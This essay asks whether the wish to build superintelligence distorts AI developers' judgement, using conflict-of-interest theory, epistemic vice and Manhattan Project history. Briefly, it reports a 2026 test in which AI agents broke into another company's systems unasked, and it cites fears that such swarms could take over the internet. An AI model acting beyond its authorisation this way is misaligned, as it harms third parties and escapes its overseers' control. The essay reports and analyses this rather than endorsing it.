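# Can the desire to build a maximally intelligent machine corrupt the judgement of AI researchers?

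## The charge against the builders, and what makes a motive corrupting

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. As of late 2026, several well-funded companies are trying to build one. Some of their leaders think it is close, and some of those same leaders say it could do catastrophic damage. Critics infer that people who keep building something they call dangerous may want it too much to judge the danger well. This worry applies to honest builders as well as dishonest ones. Medicine has dealt with a version of the problem for decades, because doctors sometimes have a stake in the drugs they test.

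### The machine and its builders

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

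Good both wanted the machine and feared it from the start. He opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building it early, but he also attached the condition that it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the definition usually drop both the claim and the condition. Barrat also found a 1998 biographical note in which Good, then 82, wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". Good thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

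Today's AI companies speak of two goals, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Many people use a slightly less demanding definition, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs. "A maximally intelligent machine" is a loose name for superintelligence. Taken literally, it overstates what some builders say they want. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for example, proposes limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people.

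The developers are the few companies that train the most capable models, and the people who lead them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* treats OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the main contenders. Meta has a division called Superintelligence Labs. There are also newer research companies, 29 of them founded in two years with $23 billion between them, according to Economist figures cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. The best known is Safe Superintelligence Inc, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving his post as OpenAI's chief scientist. On its website, the company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

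Several of these people have said plainly that what they are building could go very badly wrong. During a test in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more cheerful, telling Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" but also that everything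 had gone quite well so far.

All of them are still building AI. Amodei wants slower progress but opposes a halt. OpenAI says both that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future and that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's essay but noticed that Wang never suggested in it that Meta would slow down or stop.

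Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the companies fear competition, and that talk of dangerous machines may win them relief from fighting each other and protection from Chinese rivals. If Doctorow is right, the warnings are not evidence of danger, but they would still be evidence that self-interest affects what the builders say about risk, in this case by leading them to overstate it rather than understate it.

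### The argument in five steps

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since, made the charge in late May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports him saying that with stock options and a wish to reach a trillion dollars quickly, he would "just build a huge computer and get on with it", but that if he cared about the future of humanity, he might place many different bets in the hope of developing better beings. Hinton was talking about money. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who think superintelligence would kill everyone, name other motives as well in a 2025 book. As Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, summarises their argument, AI researchers plunge ahead for riches, for the glory of invention and for the satisfaction of solving some of the world's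 hardest puzzles. The site endorses this account of researchers' motives but declines to judge whether superintelligence would be fatal, which shows that a person can accept the charge without accepting the forecast of doom.

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Some builders strongly want the machine, for its own sake or for what it would make them.
2. Wants of this kind distort judgement, even in honest people.
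3. These people make decisions that put others at risk.
4. Present checks on developers do not correct the distortion.
5. So developers' assurances, taken alone, do not justify trust.

The first four are empirical claims, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Premise 1 concerns the motives of particular people, and the builders' official statements mostly give other motives. Amodei writes that he went into AI to speed up medicine, that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer. OpenAI names human empowerment as its core belief. There is no good reason to dismiss these accounts, but they don't settle the matter, since someone can want to cure cancer and also want to be the one who did it. Anyone who asserts premise 1 has to find evidence of that second desire in what builders have said and done elsewhere.

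Premise 2 is a psychological claim, and experimenters have studied for decades how a stake in the answer changes the way people read evidence. The argument requires only a tendency, large enough to matter, among people who are trying to be fair.

The builders mostly grant premise 3. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...", along with the societies that govern it. He means this as a reason for careful people to take part, but it is equally a reason to ask how well those people choose. Someone who sides with Doctorow, or with the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who said in reply to Wang that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming", will discount what builders say about extinction. That weakens the premise less than one might expect, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face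 were not superintelligent, and the company had no part in the decision to run the test.

Premise 4 is the one most likely to go out of date. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the access of an employee, and by November it had begun working with them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. If arrangements like these catch bad risk judgements before anyone acts on them, premise 4 is false and the conclusion no longer follows, whatever the builders' motives.

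The step to 5 also depends on an unlisted norm about when people who bear a risk may reasonably rely on someone's word. Roughly, they may rely on it if the judgement behind it is sound, or if something would expose that judgement when it is not. The argument also has a gap, because premise 1 is about "some" builders and the conclusion is about developers generally. The usual way to fill it is to add that outsiders cannot tell which builders have the distorting desires. That seems right for most of the public, but it is less obviously right for a close colleague or a regulator with good access, so the conclusion is weaker for them.

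When a person has a strong motive to believe something, listeners cannot treat that person's confidence as evidence for it. The belief may still be correct, so the motive does not show that developers are wrong about the risk, much less that they are lying.

### Primary interests, secondary interests and stealthy vices

The argument is only as clear as its definition of "corrupting." Work on professional ethics and the theory of knowledge helps define the term.

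The political theorist Dennis Thompson supplied the first in 1993, writing about medicine. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes his definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is the purpose the professional role exists to serve, such as the welfare of patients or the soundness of research. Secondary interests are anything else that might influence the decision. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) lists professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement and favours to friends and family alongside money. Thompson denied that money corrupts more than the others, and explained that rules concentrate on it because it is easier to measure.

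Thompson regards most secondary interests as legitimate, even desirable, within limits; they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. He also treats a conflict of interest as a situation that exists whether or not anyone's judgement goes wrong, so telling a surgeon that she has a conflict doesn't accuse her of anything. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had taken a first formal step towards selling shares to the public around the time that Amodei called for slower progress. That is a conflict in Thompson's sense, but by itself it doesn't show whether the prospect of a sale moved Amodei's views in either direction. Amodei says the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

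Applying the scheme to an AI developer requires deciding what the developer's primary interest is. A doctor's is seldom in doubt, but a company might say that its first duty is to its investors, and Thompson concedes that the primary interest of a role can be controversial. The leading AI developers have largely settled the question themselves. OpenAI names people's control of the future as a core belief, and Anthropic says it has tried to put caution over speed and prudence over profit. It is therefore fair to treat public safety as their primary interest and judge them by it.

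When the secondary interest wins, Thompson calls it a different kind of offence, one that may involve negligence, abuse of power, scientific misconduct or even dishonesty and bribery. Most of those words suggest someone who knew, or should have known, what she was doing. They poorly describe someone who was sincere throughout and never noticed the interest's influence. Thompson does remark that decision makers are not always fully aware of their own motives, and the US government's Office of Research Integrity likewise writes of researchers who let recognition or advancement take precedence "knowingly or unknowingly". Neither explains how a secondary interest can prevail without the person noticing.

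Quassim Cassam, a philosopher at Warwick, defines an epistemic vice as a character trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically gets in the way of knowledge and for which one can fairly criticise the person. Tanesini's review of his book on the subject mentions some of his cases, among them the arrogance and dogmatism of American politicians before the invasion of Iraq and the gullibility of a journalist who believed he had obtained Hitler's diaries. None of these cases requires a lie. In *Intellectual Vice and Self-awareness*, Cassam counts wishful thinking as a vice, classing it as a style of thinking. He also observes that some vices are "stealthy", in that they block the inquiry that would reveal them. Closed-mindedness is stealthy because a person would need an open mind to discover it, whereas a careless thinker can still collect evidence of her own carelessness.

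Wanting to build a superintelligence is not itself a vice in this sense, because a want is not a way of thinking. It does its damage through something like wishful thinking, or what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a wanted conclusion, usually without noticing. Combining Thompson's and Cassam's schemes, we can define a corrupting motive as one that shifts someone's beliefs or decisions away from what the evidence and their duties warrant, and towards what they want. Thompson's scheme covers decisions and duties, while Cassam's covers beliefs and evidence, which are harder to police.

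### A director decides whether to launch

Suppose the director of an AI company must choose whether to launch a new system now or wait. Launching early is worth 10 units to the public. A catastrophe would cost the public 1,000. If *p* is the probability that launching causes the catastrophe, then launching is worth it on balance when 10 is greater than 1,000 × *p*, which means when *p* is below 1%. (This counts the 10 units as gained even if the catastrophe follows. Dropping that assumption moves the limit to 0.99%.)

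As far as the available evidence can show, the true risk is 2%. At that level, the launch does 20 units of expected harm to the public and brings 10 units of benefit. That is a net loss of 10, so the director should wait.

The wish to be first can change her decision in two ways. She may count being first as a benefit worth another 20 units. She then compares 30 with 1,000 × *p* and accepts any risk up to 3%, so she launches after correctly estimating the risk at 2%. Or she may keep to the 1% limit, as a conscientious person would, but the wish biases her reading of the evidence. She finds the alarming test results less convincing than the reassuring ones and estimates the risk at 0.8%. She launches because she expects a loss of only 8 against a gain of 10.

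| Director | Highest risk she accepts | Risk the evidence supports | Risk she believes | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wish to be first | 1% | 2% | 2% | Waits |
| Counts being first as a benefit | 3% | 2% | 2% | Launches |
| Wishes to be first and misreads the risk | 1% | 2% | 0.8% | Launches |

The last two directors look almost the same from outside. If the third estimates every risk at two-fifths of its true size, she launches whenever the true risk is below 2.5%, while the second launches whenever it is below 3%. An observer who saw only which systems each director launched, and later learned how risky each system had been, could tell the two apart only by launches with a true risk between 2.5% and 3%.

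The second director can detect her own error, but the third probably can't. If the second director compares the risk she is taking with the limit that the public's interest supports, she will find that she is accepting 2% when the limit is 1%. The third director can run the same check and pass it. She uses the right limit, does the arithmetic correctly, and would sincerely say that she would never launch above 1%. Cassam's own examples of stealthy vices are closed-mindedness and complacency, but the third director's misreading is hidden in much the same way, because every check she runs on herself starts from a risk estimate that her wish has already distorted. To find the mistake, she needs an estimate from someone who has looked at the same evidence and doesn't share the wish.

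The figures are invented, and no one can estimate the risk of a real launch to a tenth of a percent. This uncertainty makes matters worse for the third director. Thompson observes that the more closely research follows conventional methods, the less room there is for judgement, and so for improper influence. There is no conventional method for estimating the danger of a superintelligence. If the evidence would allow a fair-minded person to give any estimate from 0.5% to 4%, that person's wishes can determine the estimate without their ignoring any fact.

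A corrupting motive is different from dishonesty and bribery. The same director would be dishonest if she believed the figure was 2% and told her board it was 0.8%. She would be taking a bribe if someone paid her to launch and both sides understood the trade. The third director does neither, since she believes what she tells the board and has made no deal. The second is also dishonest if she knows that she is weighing her own glory in the decision and conceals it.

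A faulty test could also have produced the 0.8% estimate. It would have given the same figure to a director who was hoping for a reason to delay, and another faulty test might just as easily have given 5%. To distinguish error from a corrupting motive, we would need to know whether the estimate would have changed if the director had wanted the opposite result. Nobody can test that for a single past decision, so one bad launch is poor evidence of a corrupting motive. A long series of mistakes that all favour going faster is better evidence, although a flawed method shared by the whole field could also produce that pattern.

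A director can also be ambitious without her ambition affecting her judgement. She wants to be first so badly that she stays in the office until midnight, but she judges the risk to be 2% and waits. She has a conflict of interest, because the circumstances are the same as before, but she has no corrupting motive. Any fair version of the charge against the builders must allow for directors like her. Strong desire is common among people who do difficult things well, and the second premise is a claim about how often it comes with a distorted reading of the evidence.

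### Two hard cases

Does the charge still apply to a researcher who wants the machine to exist but doesn't care about money or credit, and would be just as glad if a rival built it?

Being equally glad to see a rival build the machine protects a researcher's judgement only in part. Suppose seeing it built soon is worth 20 units to her, whoever builds it. If a rival is about to launch anyway, her own launch adds nothing to the 20, so her limit falls back to 1% and she will not cut corners to win. But if no rival is close, the machine depends on her launch, and her limit is 3% again. And if someone asks her whether every developer should stop for five years, she stands to lose the whole 20 by answering yes. She has no rivalry to distort her judgement, but her attachment to the machine can still bias how she assesses a rival's safety report or a proposed moratorium. It is therefore better to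 test whether she could conclude that nobody should build the machine yet than whether she would be glad of a rival's success.

It also matters why she would be glad. If she wants the machine only because it would cure diseases, her gladness is already included in the public's 10 units, and counting it as a secondary interest would be a mistake. That desire should fade if evidence showed that the machine would do more harm than good. Amodei describes his own position in similar terms. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. We can't tell from his statement whether he would really change a belief that so much depends on. Good's change of mind is an encouraging precedent. In a 1962 chapter he thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, which a man seeking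 personal glory would not ask for. He claimed as strongly as any builder today that human survival depended on the machine, and he later gave up that claim, although by then he was 82 and had no machine to launch.

In the other case, the fixation happens to lead to the right answer. Suppose the evidence before the third director supports a risk of only 0.5%. She shrinks the estimate to 0.2% and launches. A director with no wish to be first would have launched too. The public gains, and nobody has a complaint about the outcome.

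Her belief is still lower than the evidence warrants, so the definition covers her however things turn out. Cassam's theory has a similar implication. *Against obstructivism* (Dolin, 2025) explains that, for Cassam, a belief held dogmatically is unjustified even when it is true, so a dogmatist who is right still lacks knowledge. Cassam also said in an interview with 3:16 AM that "systematically" does not mean "invariably", so a person with a vice may still reach some correct answers.

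For a harder case, suppose the evidence supports exactly 0.8% and the director believes 0.8%, but she would have believed it whatever the tests had shown. Dolin, who argues against Cassam that bad motives should count towards intellectual vice in their own right, would probably still fault her. He thinks people who care more about status than truth have bad intellectual character even when it brings them knowledge. On the definition given above, this particular decision was not corrupted, because her belief matches a fair reading of the evidence. Her motive was still a corrupting one, because it would have led her wrong for many of the results the tests might have shown.

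People who have to live with the third director's decisions should judge her motive, because they will be exposed to her next launch as well as her last. A run of good results is weaker evidence than it seems. If each launch carried a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of ten launches without one would still be about 82%. At the 0.8% risk she believes in, it would be about 92%. Ten launches without a catastrophe are therefore nearly as likely if she is deceiving herself as if she is right.

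## Fascination with the problem

Some researchers would try to build a maximally intelligent machine even without pay or fame, because they want to know whether it can exist and how it would work. Theologians worried about this kind of curiosity long before there were computers, and some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb later worried about it too. It still looks like the most innocent of the motives that critics attribute to the builders, and it seems odd to class it with the desire for money and fame, since finding things out is a large part of a researcher's job.

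### Studiousness and curiosity

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, distinguished curiosity from the appetite for pleasure in the tenth book of his *Confessions*, around the year 400. He wrote that people who want pleasure look for what is beautiful or fragrant, while curious people also seek out the opposite, from "the lust of experiment and knowledge". As a small example of the harm, he said he no longer went to the circus to watch a dog chase a hare, but a chase he passed in open country could still distract him from some weighty thought.

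Thomas Aquinas treated the subject more systematically in the thirteenth century. He contrasted curiosity, a vice, with studiousness, a virtue that Catholic Treasury Network's *Studiousness* summarises as moderation in the desire for knowledge. In the text translated as New Advent's *Question 167. Curiosity*, Aquinas grants that knowing the truth is good in itself and finds the fault in the wanting. People may study so as to take pride in what they know, or to do wrong with it. The desire may also be "inordinate", or out of order, in any of four ways:

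- A less useful study draws someone away from one that is a duty, as with the priests whom Jerome saw reading stage plays instead of the gospels.
- Someone learns from a forbidden teacher. Aquinas had demons in mind.
- Someone studies created things without referring the knowledge to its proper end, which for Aquinas was the knowledge of God.
- Someone reaches for truths beyond his own capacity, and so easily falls into error.

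Aquinas's list of faults in the pursuit of knowledge does not include wanting to know too strongly, though he does tell an objector who holds that nobody can have too much of something essentially good that even the desire for good needs regulating. Without the theology, three of the faults still apply to a modern laboratory: neglecting a duty, losing sight of what the work was for, and overrating one's own understanding. Only the last is a mistake about the evidence, so a researcher could commit the other two while believing nothing false about the risks.

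### What Oppenheimer found technically sweet

The best-known statement of this motive is a remark about "technically sweet" problems by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He made it in 1954, at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. He was explaining his advice on the hydrogen bomb, though people often take the remark to be about the earlier bombs.

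In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer and the rest of a government advisory committee opposed an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. At his later security hearing, according to the extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he agreed that he had endorsed an annex saying a super bomb "should never be produced", and that this meant opposing any programme to build one, not only a crash programme. By early 1951 physicists had found a much better design. Oppenheimer told the hearing that when people see something "technically sweet", they build it, and argue about its use only once they have succeeded. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb. He found it hard to imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they learned by 1951.

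Oppenheimer may have been confessing that an elegant design overcame a moral objection. But a workable design also changed the strategic question, because if American physicists could build the weapon, Soviet physicists probably could too. In the same answer, he said the world would be somewhat safer if both sides could have avoided the weapon. He was also defending himself against the suspicion that he had obstructed it, so he had a reason to stress how readily he would have gone along. Still, strategy alone does not explain why he called the design "sweet" rather than "feasible".

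Before anyone knew how to build the weapon, the committee had considered whether anyone should, and its members had said no. If Oppenheimer was right about them, their opposition would have weakened as soon as a good design appeared. Asking the question early gives limited protection when people say no partly because the problem doesn't yet look solvable.

### Los Alamos without Germany

The motive is easier to see in the making of the first atomic bomb, because many of the scientists lost their original reason for building it before they had finished. They had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had evidence that Germany had no large bomb project, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test explosion at Alamogordo.

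In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat describes why he left the Manhattan Project, which he had joined with the British team. He had been uneasy since March 1944, when he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He kept his curiosity but later moved into medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how others would apply his work.

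Rotblat wrote that the colleagues who stayed on the Manhattan Project most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and felt that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat was writing four decades later, without having counted how many people gave each reason, and he was describing only a minority, the scientists with "a social conscience". He thought most of the rest were content to let other people decide. His account therefore can't establish how common the motive was, but it does show how curiosity affected the judgement of those who admitted to it. They put off the question of using the bomb until after a test that would make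 the answer matter less, rather than persuading themselves that the bomb was harmless.

In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, Richard Feynman told the BBC in 1981 that he had at first been reluctant to interrupt his own research to work on the atomic bomb. He was in his twenties, and joined because the Germans might build one. When Germany fell, "not the singlest thought" came to him that he should reconsider, and he later called this failure immoral. He had explained in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos From Below*, that people start for a good reason, the hard work becomes a pleasure and an excitement, and then "you stop thinking, you know; you just stop."

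Feynman became fascinated with the bomb only after he arrived at Los Alamos. Likewise, someone's reasons for joining an AI company, even if entirely admirable, are weak evidence of why they stay. His case also differs from those of the two directors who launched too early. One of them gave weight to her own glory and the other underestimated the risk, but Feynman made no estimate at all, so an auditor who checked his calculations for bias would have found nothing wrong.

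Other explanations are possible. Feynman's wife died shortly before the test, and he may have had little attention left for anything beyond his work. He also credited the mathematician John von Neumann with teaching him that he need not feel responsible for the world he lived in, which is closer to a principle than to a lapse of thought.

Absorption in the problem did not make Feynman careless about danger in general. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was purifying uranium, and the Army had overlooked the fact that water slows neutrons and so greatly reduces the amount of uranium needed for a dangerous reaction. Feynman inspected the plant and found boxes of material stacked on both sides of the same wall. He told the officers that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff understood how the neutrons worked. By his account, the plant would otherwise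 have blown up. He was excellent at noticing hazards that were part of the technical problem, but he missed a change in the reason for working on it, which he could not have learned from the physics. An AI researcher could likewise be very good at finding faults in a model and never ask whether anyone should be training it.

Feynman remembered that while everyone else was celebrating the bomb, Robert Wilson, the physicist who had recruited him, sat moping about the terrible thing they had made. Wilson judged himself more harshly than Feynman did. In remarks collected in Word and Silence's *week of the bomb wednesday* (2019), he recalled an intense discussion at Los Alamos about why they were continuing once the war was virtually won. Afterwards he could not understand why he had not left, except that leaving "simply was not in the air" and he knew of nobody who had done it. Rotblat had left,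 but security officers had forbidden him to tell his colleagues why, on pain of arrest according to The New York Review of Books, and he had agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Wilson did question why the work was continuing, so absorption in it can't be the only reason he stayed. He also had no example to follow, partly because of official secrecy.

In June 1945, a month before the test, a committee under James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the Secretary of War a report on the consequences of using the bomb. The laboratory had finished most of its share of the work by then, which fits Feynman's explanation fairly well, since people with less to do had more time to think. The report also shows that Oppenheimer's rule of building first and arguing afterwards did not hold for everyone.

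### Gadget worshippers and compulsive programmers

In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat said that scientists in the weapons laboratories of the 1950s became engrossed in inventing new gadgets, and that the arms race was mostly a "game" (the interviewer's word) between scientists on both sides. By then Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), had his own name for people who were too fond of machines.

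In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener defends curiosity about machines but criticizes people he calls gadget worshippers. He considers the study of automata legitimate and says that fixed bounds on curiosity stultify human intelligence. He attributes the gadget worshipper's admiration for machines to two other motives. The first is impatience with people, who are unreliable and answer back, and it belongs with the wish for control. The second is a desire to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by handing it to a device that seems objective. Wiener compares this to issuing blank cartridges to a firing squad so that each man can believe he did not kill anyone. He concedes that this second motive is hard to establish in any particular case.

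Wiener also thought that the worshippers' wishes affected their beliefs. Gadget-minded people expected automation to relieve them of difficult thinking. He considered this "palpably false". A goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek its makers' goals, so its makers must foresee far more than before. Someone who wants a machine in order to avoid hard decisions has a motive to overlook those involved in making it.

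Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, saw a danger in the work of programming itself. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, Weizenbaum (1976) began with Lord Acton's remark that power corrupts. Programmers create worlds that run by whatever laws they choose, so he would have been astonished if the remark did not apply to them. The corruption he described was a compulsion to program. Young men worked at the console for twenty or thirty hours at a time, slept on cots beside it and could talk about nothing but their programs.

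Weizenbaum distinguished compulsive programmers from people who merely worked hard. A dedicated programmer wants to solve a problem. He discusses it with others, thinks away from the machine, may let someone else run the program, documents his work and then moves on to other things. The compulsive programmer treats the problem as an excuse to use the computer. His projects are grandiose and have vague goals, he hardly ever documents them, and he tends to abandon them when they require knowledge from outside computing. When his console time is running out, he makes one large change after another without recording them, and can destroy weeks of his own work.

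In an earlier version of the essay, Weizenbaum (1975) went further and claimed to see "no discontinuity" between the compulsive programmer's motives and those of modern scientists and technologists generally. His observations could not support such a broad claim. His portrait of the compulsive programmer also contains no names or numbers, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, challenged him on this in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). McCarthy asked him to name a compulsive programmer or two, or else to say how many worked in MIT's laboratories, and proposed a debate on whether such people existed "in a significant sense". In another context, McCarthy mentioned a magazine article whose author complained that nobody can defend herself against an attack on what she is rather than on anything she has done. That complaint applies to any charge about motives,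 and it is a good reason to prefer Weizenbaum's list of habits to his diagnosis.

### Hinton before and after 2023

Geoffrey Hinton has acknowledged that fascination with discovery motivated his own research. Raffi Khatchadourian reported in the New Yorker in 2015 that Hinton had told the philosopher Nick Bostrom he expected political systems to use advanced AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New York Times reported in 2023 that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about technical sweetness when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but no longer did.

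On leaving Google that year, Hinton told the newspaper that he no longer believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, remembers an enthusiastic advocate of an unfashionable method and doubts that even Hinton then grasped where it would lead. So for most of his career, Hinton was probably not ignoring strong evidence. The 2015 remark is more troubling, because he already expected serious harm and gave discovery as his reason for going on. The fascination seems to have affected what he did more than what he believed. He still changed his mind when the evidence about timing changed, which counts against the idea that such people can't be persuaded, although by then he was in his mid-seventies and his method had succeeded.

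Two statements from 2025 are milder. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the nature of reality and consciousness had fascinated him since childhood, and that he saw AI as the ultimate tool for advancing knowledge. Aquinas might have approved of this kind of desire, since Hassabis wants the machine for a further end. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a sense of beauty and simplicity guides his research, and that a belief formed this way sustains a researcher when experiments contradict it. He was talking about research ideas, where such persistence is often useful because the experiment may have a bug. Someone who treated an alarming safety test the same way would make the same mistake as the director who read a 2% risk as 0.8%.

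### Telling absorption from fixation

Curiosity drives nearly all good science, so a builder's curiosity is very weak evidence that she is reckless. If 95 of every 100 careful researchers and 99 of every 100 reckless ones were fascinated by their problem, learning that a researcher is fascinated would raise the odds that she is reckless by only about 4%. Curiosity also has an advantage over money as a motive, because a person who wants to know how a machine works should also want to know whether it is dangerous, and would not be satisfied with a comforting falsehood.

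This defence holds for questions that people can answer by study, and Feynman's inspection of Oak Ridge supports it. It is weaker when people can get the answer only by building the technology. Only an explosion could have satisfied the physicists who wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Most scientists can satisfy their curiosity without endangering anybody outside the laboratory, so their wishes seldom conflict with their duties. But a researcher who longs to see what a superintelligence would be like is in the same position as the physicists, and a long moratorium would deny her the answer.

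Fascination feels much the same whether or not it corrupts judgement, so outsiders have to look at conduct. They can check whether researchers ask "should we?" before they succeed or only afterwards. After Oppenheimer's testimony, it also seems wise to check whether the researchers recorded the reasons for their answer. If a developer decides against training a system because nobody could control it, then reverses the decision after finding a cheaper way to train it, the record will show that the original objection still stands.

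Feynman observed that once people have decided on a project, they go on working for its success. That is reasonable, because nobody can reconsider the decision every day. He blamed himself only for failing to reconsider when his reason for joining disappeared. The same standard can apply to AI developers. A developer that justifies its work by the danger of less careful rivals should be able to say what it would do if those rivals stopped.

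Weizenbaum's signs apply to companies with some adjustment. Absorbed researchers can state their goal, keep records that others can follow, consult people who know things they don't, and hand the work over. Fixated researchers resist all this and take bigger risks as a deadline approaches. Long hours are weak evidence either way. It also matters whether people who leave on principle can tell their colleagues why, since Wilson might have acted differently if he had known about Rotblat.

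All of these signs can mislead. A company can hold a solemn discussion and carry on regardless, as Wilson and his colleagues did, so such discussions are stronger evidence of sound judgement if one has ever led to a cancelled project or a costly delay. A team with no such history may be fixated, or it may not yet have had a good reason to stop.

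## The wish for status, control and a place in history

A researcher who only wanted to know how a superintelligence works would be content to read about it in a rival's paper. Critics of AI developers usually have in mind people who want more than that, and they call this motive ambition or ego. Those words cover at least three wishes. People who want status want credit for the machine. People who want control want to decide what it does and who may use it. Others want the machine to matter in the history of the world, or even of the universe.

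A builder can want status, or control, or to serve a cosmic purpose, without wanting the other two, and each wish is liable to make them misjudge different things. Someone who wants status might accept a Nobel Prize and let a government take the machine away. Someone who wants control might prefer to run the machine without being publicly known. A person with a cosmic purpose could give up both recognition and control, so long as the machine existed and flourished.

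### Credit goes to whoever is first

The sociologist Robert Merton studied scientists' wish for credit in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Scientists had quarrelled for three centuries over who discovered what. Modest people quarrelled as well as vain ones, and bystanders with nothing to gain often joined in, so Merton doubted that egotism was the main cause. Scientists are expected to add something new to knowledge, and their reward is mostly recognition. Only the first discoverer adds something new, so that person gets the recognition. On this account, scientists learn to care about being first because their profession rewards it.

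Scientists are also expected to be modest, and Merton used Charles Darwin to show how this conflicts with the wish for credit. In 1856 Darwin told the geologist Charles Lyell that he rather hated the idea of writing for priority, but would be vexed if anyone published his doctrines before him. Two years later Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper containing the same theory. Darwin then wrote that he would rather burn his whole book than have anyone think he had behaved in a paltry spirit.

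In an AI company, the wish for status would mostly affect judgements about whether a system is ready to release. A month of extra safety testing delays public use by only a month, but the builder may lose her place in the textbooks, so she will tend to find reasons why the testing is unnecessary. She will also tend to underrate what rivals have done. She could play down the danger or exaggerate it, because a machine that might end the world is a grander achievement than one that can't. People can also win status by being careful, and companies compete for that reputation. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction" and rule by a small elite, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a caricature.

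### The case for impure motives

Some philosophers of science think the wish for credit does more good than harm. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that a field can do better when its members want fame than when each simply follows the evidence. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, a summary of the paper, explains that this argument rests on a distinction between individual rationality, which is skill in assessing evidence, and collective rationality, which is whatever brings a whole community towards the truth.

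A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two can conflict. Nine researchers are trying to solve a problem, and there are two methods, at most one of which works. Based on the evidence, method A has a 60% chance of working and method B has a 30% chance. One person trying the right method is enough to solve the problem. If all nine choose A because it has more evidence behind it, the field succeeds 60% of the time.

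Suppose instead that each of them wants the prize for solving the problem, and that everyone using the right method is equally likely to solve it first. If all nine work on A, each has just under a 7% chance of winning. Anyone who moves to B alone has a 30% chance. People keep moving until six are on A and three are on B, when each has a 10% chance and nobody gains by switching. The field then has a 90% chance of solving the problem. Public-spirited researchers could achieve the same result if they could see one another's choices and agree on who should work on the less promising method, but the wish for credit produces it without such an agreement.

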